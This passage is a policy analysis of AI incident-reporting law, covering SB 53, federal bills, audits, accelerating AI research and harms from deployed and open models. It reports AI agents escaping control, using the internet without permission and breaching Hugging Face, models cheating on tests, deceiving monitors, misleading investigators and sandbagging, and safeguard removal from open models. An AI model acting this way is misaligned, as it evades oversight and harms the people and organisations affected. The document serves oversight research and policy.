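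OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" extends the definition to some near-misses, and an engineer could apply the definition quickly. But it fits the Hugging Face breach so closely that it leaves out most other dangers. It excludes the incident in early July when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own systems, because they did not need to bypass anyone else's security. It also excludes a model that deceives its monitors, alters the training of its successor or shows skill with pathogens. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, which might prevent some of these events but would not by itself ensure that the state learns about them.

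Nathan Calvin of Encode AI still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers, and it helps to have OpenAI say so. California's legislature had ten days left in its session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. Any change they did not pass by August 31 has to wait for the new legislature, which first meets on December 7.

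### The bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers have proposed several reporting systems, some of which would replace California's. The main one began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which largely overlaps with the draft on catastrophic risk. The table describes that bill as introduced and lists Trahan's later revision under its status.

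| Proposal | Unreleased models | Near-misses | Recipient of reports | Power to investigate | Effect on state law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Yes, safety frameworks must cover internal use | Partly, developers must report hazards that auditors find | CAISI, the federal testing body | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 4 |
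| AI Incident Reporting Act (House reporting bill) | Yes, if the Commerce Department designates the model | Yes, in a separate clause | Secretary of Commerce | Subpoenas and sworn testimony to check compliance | No general override, but limits how states may use reports | Introduced June 25 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes | Partly, theft of weights and loss of control count without harm | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Licensed auditors, with extra audits on request | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Sent to House committees July 23; revised by December to keep stronger state laws |
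| Senate disclosure bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the FTC enforces | The FTC's existing subpoenas | Unclear | Announced September 24 |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Yes, models need approval before release | Unclear | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Government-run system of evaluations | Keeps stronger state laws | Announced in early December |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Unclear | Unclear | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Government-run system of evaluations | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft, early December |

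The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the role of CAISI and the auditors in the June draft. Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford sponsor the Senate disclosure bill, according to Gold. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the two newest proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would all give the government power to block dangerous models.

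Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in the first part of 2027.

Other Senate proposals focus on the release of models. Senator Mark Warner's July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an AI Risk Board and enable testing of frontier models before public release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that three senior senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A check at release would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

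#### The House reporting bill

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House reporting bill on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That was almost a month before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to report a listed event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it has occurred.

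The list is much wider than SB 53's. It includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have. Attempted theft of weights counts if it had a credible chance of success. Capabilities that could seriously help an attacker with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also count, whether or not anyone has used them.

If the bill had been in force and covered the model, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' unauthorised internet use by about June 2, a week after staff noticed it and more than five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill exempts some behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, but these agents were in a training run.

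A separate clause covers near-misses. It applies when a listed kind of incident or harm was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only luck or someone outside the company prevented it. For example, the developer would have to file a report if a model gave a user instructions for making a pathogen and only the user's lack of skill prevented harm. The clause would not apply if the developer's own filter had stopped the instructions at the last moment, although aviation's near-miss reports do include such last-second escapes. This gap matters less than it otherwise would because the bill already counts a model's failed attempts to escape control.

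The bill also requires reports on models that can speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. But the model must have shown the ability "when unprompted". Lab models usually speed up research because staff ask them to, so a company could argue that the clause almost never applies. Congress could fix this by deleting "when unprompted".

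Under the bill's most important protection for companies, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the report to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and the company would remain liable for anything others proved independently. This is a good substitute for anonymity, but it goes further than aviation's protection because it also covers a company that deliberately ignored a known danger. Congress could limit the protection to unintended failures, as the FAA does.

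#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps SB 53's four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement for two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, within 72 hours of having facts that make it reasonable to believe either has happened. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

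The act does not define loss of control, so companies could still argue about where it begins. In May, OpenAI might have said that agents using the internet without permission were still under its control. That would have been much harder to argue on July 5, when responders found agents in control of an internal system. A report would then have been due by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

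The act would also fix some of SB 53's rules on internal-use summaries. The Under Secretary would have to review each summary, and a company would need the Under Secretary's agreement to replace the three-month schedule with another.

Unlike Cal OES, the federal government could also act on what it learned. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a lab's development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary could order a suspension only if the danger was imminent and met the size threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. As *Congress moves at tech pace* observes, the government would learn about many events but could act only on large ones.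 A near-miss report might show officials that a lab was losing control of its agents without giving them grounds to stop the test.

Moran's bill requires developers to report on more kinds of danger but gives the government no such power to halt a model. Neither bill sends reports to a recipient as neutral as NASA. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official who receives reports also writes the rules and licenses the auditors. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce can fine companies up to $2 million a day, though only for breaking the reporting law. CAISI's role would be closer to NASA's if Congress had it receive the reports and left enforcement to someone else.

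#### What would happen to state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

In this exchange, California would gain a wider reporting trigger than its own, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations. But California would lose the power to go further if the federal rules proved too weak. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". SB 53's protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger would probably survive, because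 the FRONTIER Act does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it takes over. However, an employee could no longer rely on reporting a breach of SB 53's transparency rules if California could not enforce them.

None of the three leading bills in Congress in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. If one of them passed, a lab might have to report the same event to the federal government, California, New York and Illinois, and a common form would save it a good deal of work.

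### Audits as a check on reports

Even an honest lab will miss events it should have reported, as hospitals do. An outside auditor could use the inspector general's method to measure how many, by drawing a random sample of the lab's security alerts and agent transcripts and checking whether the lab had reported every event that qualified.

If the auditor examined 300 records and found no omissions, they could be 95 percent confident that omissions made up less than about 1 percent of all records (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But in a caseload of 20,000, 1 percent is still 200 events. Because the most important near-misses are rare, the auditor should also read every alert above a certain severity and talk to staff in private.

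Some labs will soon have outside auditors without any new law. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's AI task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies that had agreed. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the first auditors may start work without common standards to check against.

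The main objection is that the companies can limit what they have volunteered to do. Thirteen days before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that earlier voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach supports their point, because the company let investigators see a great deal but excluded the weeks when its staff had missed the warnings. An auditor under the accord could face similar limits, and a company could end the arrangement when it became uncomfortable.

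The commitment may still have some force. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and then prevents one would disappoint the White House, and might give the FTC a case for deception. The accord also lets auditors practice before any law requires audits.

The FRONTIER Act would require audits at two levels. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether their safeguards were good enough, including those for internal use. This organisation could see unredacted records and would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at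 the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

The developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The act requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report by Congress's own auditors on whether the auditing industry is independent enough. Financial auditing has similar protections, yet auditors exposed fewer corporate frauds than employees did in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Letting the government assign auditors would remove some of the pressure to please a client. The continuous assessments would also start slowly, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence.

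### Cost, volume and honest testing

OpenAI has said that stronger security for its training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes could create a "moat" around established companies by forcing smaller competitors to pay for similar staff and technology. OpenAI warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs of regulation.

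Most of that cost is for monitoring and security, though, which a company needs anyway if it trains models able to break into other businesses. Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they also help OpenAI. A law can exempt small companies from the most expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act does by basing audits on both revenue and spending. But it should still require them to report an escape, because a small lab's model can do just as much damage.

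Over-reporting is a more serious problem. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and Moran's bill sets no minimum severity for a model that tries to deceive its evaluators. A lab that ran thousands of tests a week might have to send the Commerce Department hundreds of nearly identical reports. The department could instead let developers list familiar kinds of misbehaviour in a monthly table, and require individual reports only for events that are new or caused damage. Congress would have to relax the bill's seven-day deadline to allow this. There would still be far fewer reports than in aviation, but an AI report may take days to understand, while an experienced pilot can understand most aviation reports in minutes.

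A duty to report dangerous capabilities could also discourage companies from looking for them, as SB 53's internal-use summaries may already do. Voluntary disclosure has a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A rule that applies to every lab reduces that disadvantage only if it also sets a minimum amount of testing. The FRONTIER Act would let the government set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must describe how a developer assesses its models. Moran's bill has no testing requirement.

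Limits on the use of reports would help too. Under Moran's bill, prosecutors could not use a lab's report of a dangerous capability against it. A lab that kept quiet about the capability would have no such protection if the records later came out, and could be fined for every day it had failed to report.

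## How much warning the channels give if AI research speeds up

Reporting rules set timelines in hours, days and quarters. The faster a lab's research moves, the more changes inside the lab in that time. In November 2026, outsiders got their best measurement so far of how fast that research is moving.

### Evidence of acceleration

From August to October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, the kind that software can grade.

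The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or it may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

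METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One of those factors may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to these models.

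Outsiders could easily have missed the faster progress at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. Readers of METR's study can't check most of the case for it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

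An October test by Epoch AI, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), had a less dramatic result. It examined whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15 percent of that method's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

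Both findings can be right, because METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete one research project alone. METR also understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A lab can therefore speed up a great deal before it has an automated researcher, a possibility that METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing.

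#### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how good the training methods are. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the present speed-up at perhaps ten times, which would be like giving each researcher "ten days for every day that passes in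 the outside world".

Informal reports from Anthropic staff of a speed-up of about 12 times are weak evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI tools increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

### The chance that a warning gets out

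A simple model can show how these channels might perform when something serious happens inside a lab. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

For the company's own report to work, staff have to notice the event, the event has to meet the legal trigger, the company has to report it fully, and the recipient has to understand the report. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. Then:

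0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

The company's report would give the government a useful warning about one time in nine.

For employees, suppose that *n* people know about the event and each has a chance *p* of speaking up in time. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 0.05, this gives 0.64 when 20 people know and 0.23 when five do. The value of 0.05 is a guess, and the research on corporate fraud cannot supply a better one because it does not include a count of everyone who knew and said nothing.

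| Chance of a warning | 20 people know | 5 people know |
|---|---|---|
| From the company's report | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| From at least one employee | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| From either, if the channels are independent | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| From either, if half the time everyone at the lab wrongly thinks the event is harmless | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| From either, if one office has to understand both kinds of warning | 0.36 | 0.20 |

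The trigger limits warnings through the company's channel more than any other step. If every serious event met the trigger, the chance of a warning would rise from 0.11 to 0.36. It would rise to 0.22 if the recipient understood perfectly, and to less than 0.14 with either perfect noticing or complete reports. A legislature that could fix only one step should therefore widen the trigger.

When both channels operate, the number of people who know matters most. If each person has a 5 percent chance of speaking up, there is an even chance that at least one of 14 people will. Legal protection makes a bigger difference, proportionally, in a small group. If it doubled each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least one employee speaks up would rise by about four-fifths for five people, to 0.41, but by little more than a third for 20 people, to 0.88.

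#### When both channels fail together

The first three rows of the table are too optimistic because the two channels can fail for the same reasons. A company that keeps a project secret tells fewer employees about it and makes those employees more nervous about talking. It is also likely to interpret the legal trigger for incident reports narrowly.

Shared optimism has a similar effect. In the fourth row, everyone at the lab thinks the event is harmless half the time, so nobody speaks up and the company decides that it does not have to report. The rest of the time, each employee is twice as likely to speak up as in the independent case, and the event is twice as likely to meet the trigger. The averages stay the same, but with 20 people the chance of a warning falls from 0.68 to 0.45, because extra witnesses don't help when they all make the same mistake.

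AI experts can share a mistaken expectation. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both changed their minds when they saw the data. A lab's employees see more data than outsiders do, but they also hear their managers' explanation of it every day.

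The last row drops the optimistic assumptions and also assumes that an office without AI experts may fail to understand an employee's warning for the same reason that it fails to understand the company's report. The independent case instead treats the warning as useful as soon as the employee gives it. With 20 witnesses, hiring people who understood every warning would then raise the chance from 0.36 to 0.72, while a perfect trigger would raise it only to 0.45. With five witnesses, either improvement would raise it to about 0.39.

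Even the model's figure of 0.9 for full reporting may be too high. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

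The public statement may have matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the possibility an official would most want to know about. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Because SB 53's internal-use summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell which version Cal OES received, if it received either.

### Deadlines when research moves faster

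A warning also has to arrive while it still describes the lab's models. If research moved at ten times today's pace, a lab would make as much progress in the 15 days California allows for filing a report as it now makes in 150 days. The next internal-use summary comes an average of 45 days after an event at a random point in a quarter, and in that time the lab would make as much progress as it now makes in 450 days.

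| Wait | Equivalent at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|
| 24 hours, for an imminent danger to life | 10 days |
| 72 hours, the New York and Illinois deadline | 30 days |
| 15 days, California's ordinary deadline | 150 days |
| 45 days, the average wait for a quarterly summary | 450 days |
| 78 days, the length of METR's study at Anthropic | 780 days |

Tenfold acceleration of overall progress is hypothetical. Cotra estimates that researchers already work ten times as fast, but this corresponds to a doubling of overall progress. At the doubled pace METR measured, a 15-day deadline spans about 30 days of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, so the loss of warning is modest.

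The deadlines also don't include the time people take to recognise an event and to understand the report. A legislature can shorten a deadline, but an official who needs two weeks to assess a report will still need them when the lab is moving faster. At ten times today's pace, the lab would make as much progress in those two weeks as it now makes in 140 days.

Outside assessment is already slow compared with the research it covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the models Anthropic had on July 15, but METR published it on November 5, 113 days later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If research moved ten times faster, the same delay would cover about three years of progress at today's pace.

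### Fewer witnesses and no single event

Research-led progress needs fewer and fewer people to do the work, a problem that fraud investigators rarely face. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code each quarter as in 2021–2025, according to a company figure reported by Tom's Hardware. If that engineer spends the same time checking code as before, each line gets an eighth as much checking time.

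In the model, this reduces *n*, the number of people who know about an event. When *n* falls from 20 to five, the chance of a warning from either channel falls from 0.68 to 0.31, and with only one witness it falls to 0.15. If AI agents run an experiment and other AI agents check it, there may be no human witness. The company is then also less likely to notice the event and report it. The few people who still see everything will probably be senior staff with a lot of equity and close ties to the managers they would have to report.

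Labs can replace some of the lost witnesses with automated monitoring, which can examine far more than people could. But a 2026 outside review by METR found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own agents. An alert also has to reach a person willing to tell someone outside the company.

Gradual acceleration is harder still to report, because there is no single event to report. If a lab's pace of research doubled smoothly over a year, it would rise by about 6 percent a month, and no one day's increase would amount to a critical safety incident. An employee who wanted to warn the government would have to pick an arbitrary day to do it, and could always wait for the next month's figures.

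People who had studied the question closely could not agree whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, Cotra concluded from METR's study that the company had already crossed it.

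### Reasons to expect more warning

These calculations may make the channels look weaker than they are. A large training run still involves many people, including those who prepare the data, keep the chips working and test the result. If 100 people understood that something was seriously wrong, and each had a 5 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one would speak up would be over 99 percent. A lab would find it hard to hide a change in its whole research programme from its staff, even if it could hide a single experiment.

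However, only people who understand what they are seeing should count towards *n*. Several people at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach, but none of them is publicly known to have warned anyone outside the company.

Computing power may also prevent research from reaching ten times today's pace. In Cotra's simple model, if experiments had no more computing power than now, researchers would have to work 100 times as fast to find better methods ten times as fast. This illustrates Erdil and Barnett's argument that the need for experiments limits how much AI can speed up AI research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is.

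Some researchers also doubt that current tests reveal much about the hardest parts of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on the AI as Normal Technology website, points out that most such tests cover narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Agents did not succeed in two case studies of less well-defined research. METR also acknowledges that its own result may not extend to messier work. If progress depends on that work, the labs will need many human researchers for longer, and the legal deadlines will remain adequate for longer.

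The best argument on this side is that one credible warning can be enough. Anthropic invited METR in, and the Associated Press reported the findings the day they came out, so the public learned of the acceleration at Anthropic without an incident report, a leaked summary or a whistleblower. Mowshowitz writes that the study led many people to expect faster progress. A government that took such a warning seriously would not need one from every channel.

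But Anthropic chose to issue the invitation, and no outsider has published a comparable study of how fast research is moving at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A lab would have good reason not to invite one if its progress had sped up more than it wanted to admit. Anthropic's statement to investors is less voluntary, because American law punishes companies that mislead investors. This helps only with companies that sell shares to the public, and only on matters that could affect the share price.

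### Reports triggered by capability

One way to report gradual change is to choose a capability level in advance and require a report when a model reaches it, so that there is a specific date to report. Some labs already set such levels for themselves. Google DeepMind has two for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, and the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching such a level by late 2027.

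A company that sets its own threshold also decides when it has reached that threshold. Model cards are also a weak form of warning because companies normally publish them when they release the model. A law could instead require a confidential report within 72 hours of an internal test result, whether or not the company planned a release.

The wording of the threshold would matter a great deal. If a developer had to report only once it concluded that AI had doubled its pace, Anthropic could have kept quiet in August, since its central estimate was just below two. If it had to report as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling, its sentence about what "seems plausible" would have been enough to require a report. The second rule would produce some false alarms, but they would do little harm if a report led first to a visit from an expert.

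A single threshold at twice the normal pace would also trigger reports late. A law could add lower thresholds, such as 1.25 and 1.5 times the normal pace, so officials would have time to hire people and plan before the pace doubled. These earlier reports would need only a few figures.

Thresholds can also address part of the speed problem. Suppose a developer had to test its best internal model and report the result each time its score on an agreed index rose by a set number of points, instead of every three months. Reports would then arrive more often as research accelerated, and the amount of progress between them would stay about the same, although people would have to read them faster.

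This depends on an index that still works. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When models get nearly full marks on a test, it can no longer show how much better the next model is, so an agency would have to keep replacing its tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, or a company might test it with too little computing power to reveal what it can do.

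### Resident inspectors

An inspector who works inside a lab, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants, could learn of a change the same week, without waiting for the company to decide that it meets the definition of a reportable incident. The inspector would read internal test results and attend meetings about new models, and could ask an engineer why an experiment had stopped.

In the model, an inspector bypasses two of the company's four steps, the trigger and the full report. If the inspector learned of only half of the serious events and understood 80 percent of those, the chance of a warning would be 0.4, nearly four times the figure for the company's report. Employees could also talk to an inspector who already knew the systems. If research moved at ten times today's pace, a warning that took one day to reach the government would arrive after the equivalent of ten days'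 progress at today's pace, instead of 150 or 450.

In METR's study, the team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. If permanent teams were the same size, staffing one at each of the five to eight companies that fall under SB 53's rules for large developers would take between 13 and 20 people. A government could afford that many, even if it had to match the labs' pay.

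METR's team also worked as Anthropic's guest, without the powers an inspector would need. Anthropic gave the team what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data", but did not give it unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report. A government inspector would need a legal right to enter and to send unredacted evidence to officials with the clearance to read it. Congress could get some of the same evidence now by subpoena. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that it ask for METR's full report.

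Inspectors can fail too. Those who spend every day at a company may come to share its optimism, so an agency should move them between labs every year or two. But an inspector who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI would know one competitor's secrets while working at the other, and both companies would want strict rules on what the inspector could say. Above all, inspectors who must rely on reports written by AI agents, because no person at the lab has read the underlying work, will see little more than the company's managers do.

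## Reporting when the harm comes from widespread use

An inspector inside Anthropic would not notice that nurses at a hospital had stopped checking the doses an AI tool suggested. If progress is diffusion-led, as Narayanan, Kapoor, Erdil and Barnett expect, much of the harm will come from cases like this, and the organisations that use AI will hold most of the evidence.

A developer can see what its model told a customer if the contract lets it keep and read the logs, but it rarely sees what the customer did next. When a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, each refusal can look reasonable on its own. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares a year of refusals and finds that the model turned down one group far more often than similar applicants in another. The bank has those records, and its regulator can ask for them.

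Many of these harms are also too rare in any one place for anyone there to notice a pattern. Suppose an AI tool suggests a dangerous dose once in every 50,000 uses, and 500 hospitals each use it 10,000 times a year. Together they will see about 100 dangerous suggestions a year. A single hospital will see one every five years on average, and has less than a 2 percent chance of seeing two in the same year. Its staff will probably treat the one they see as an isolated mistake. If staff report these events as rarely as they reported patient harm in the inspector general's 2012 study, only about 14 of the 100 will enter any hospital's reporting system. None of them would come near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

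### Open models and agents

The developer of an open-weight model may know even less. Once it has published the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, in some cases within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though its answer may not have been a working recipe. The developer would not have learned that he had asked.

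In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They first object to laws that use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. An agent's danger also depends on how much it does without supervision, where it works and which tools it can use. A small model that can place orders with a hospital pharmacy may do more damage than a frontier model that can only chat.

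Such agents are already common. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

Because the developers of open models cannot observe incidents, Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain. That could include the company that hosts a model, the one that builds an agent from it and the one that deploys the agent. New York's law, by contrast, places duties on large developers and does not regulate the businesses that deploy their models, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law-firm note. California's lawmakers knowingly left a similar gap. They found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller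 companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

Supply-chain reporting would work well for a bank or a hospital, which has suppliers, contracts and a reputation to protect, but it would do little about criminals who run an open model on their own machines. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face breach. The demonstration is not evidence of how often criminals use open models this way. If someone released such a worm, its victims would probably be the first to know.

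The memo also points out that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. A hospital that asks its AI agent why it ordered the wrong drug should therefore check the answer against the pharmacy's own records.

### Attacks that the victims reported

In autumn 2026, governments learned of a rise in AI-assisted attacks mainly from the organisations under attack. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally designed for authorised security testing, direct AI agents to find and exploit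 weaknesses. The NCSC named six, of which Artex was receiving the most attention.

The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models, or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. The developer of an open model would have seen nothing. A commercial developer might have noticed a reseller's unusual traffic without knowing who was behind it. Even then, SB 53 would not have required a report unless the attack did catastrophic harm.

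Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has better figures because it requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. It received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. At least 588 of the October cases each affected fewer than 100,000 people, so a regulator that received reports of only the largest leaks would have missed most of the increase.

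The Japanese figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that attackers probably used AI tools in many of the cases, and a company that finds an intruder in its systems often cannot tell which model, if any, helped. One attack on a cloud provider can affect several of its customers and lead to several reports. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher.

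The British agency had staff who could recognise the attackers' tools, and the Japanese commission had a count because companies were legally required to report. A government with both could see how fast AI-assisted attacks were growing. Such reports can also lead to practical advice without a lab's help. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

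### The EU's rule for AI in use

The European Union has written a reporting rule specifically for harm from AI in use, but companies will not have to follow it until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the text as lawmakers amended it in July 2026. The rule applies to the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, and those that keep regulated products safe.

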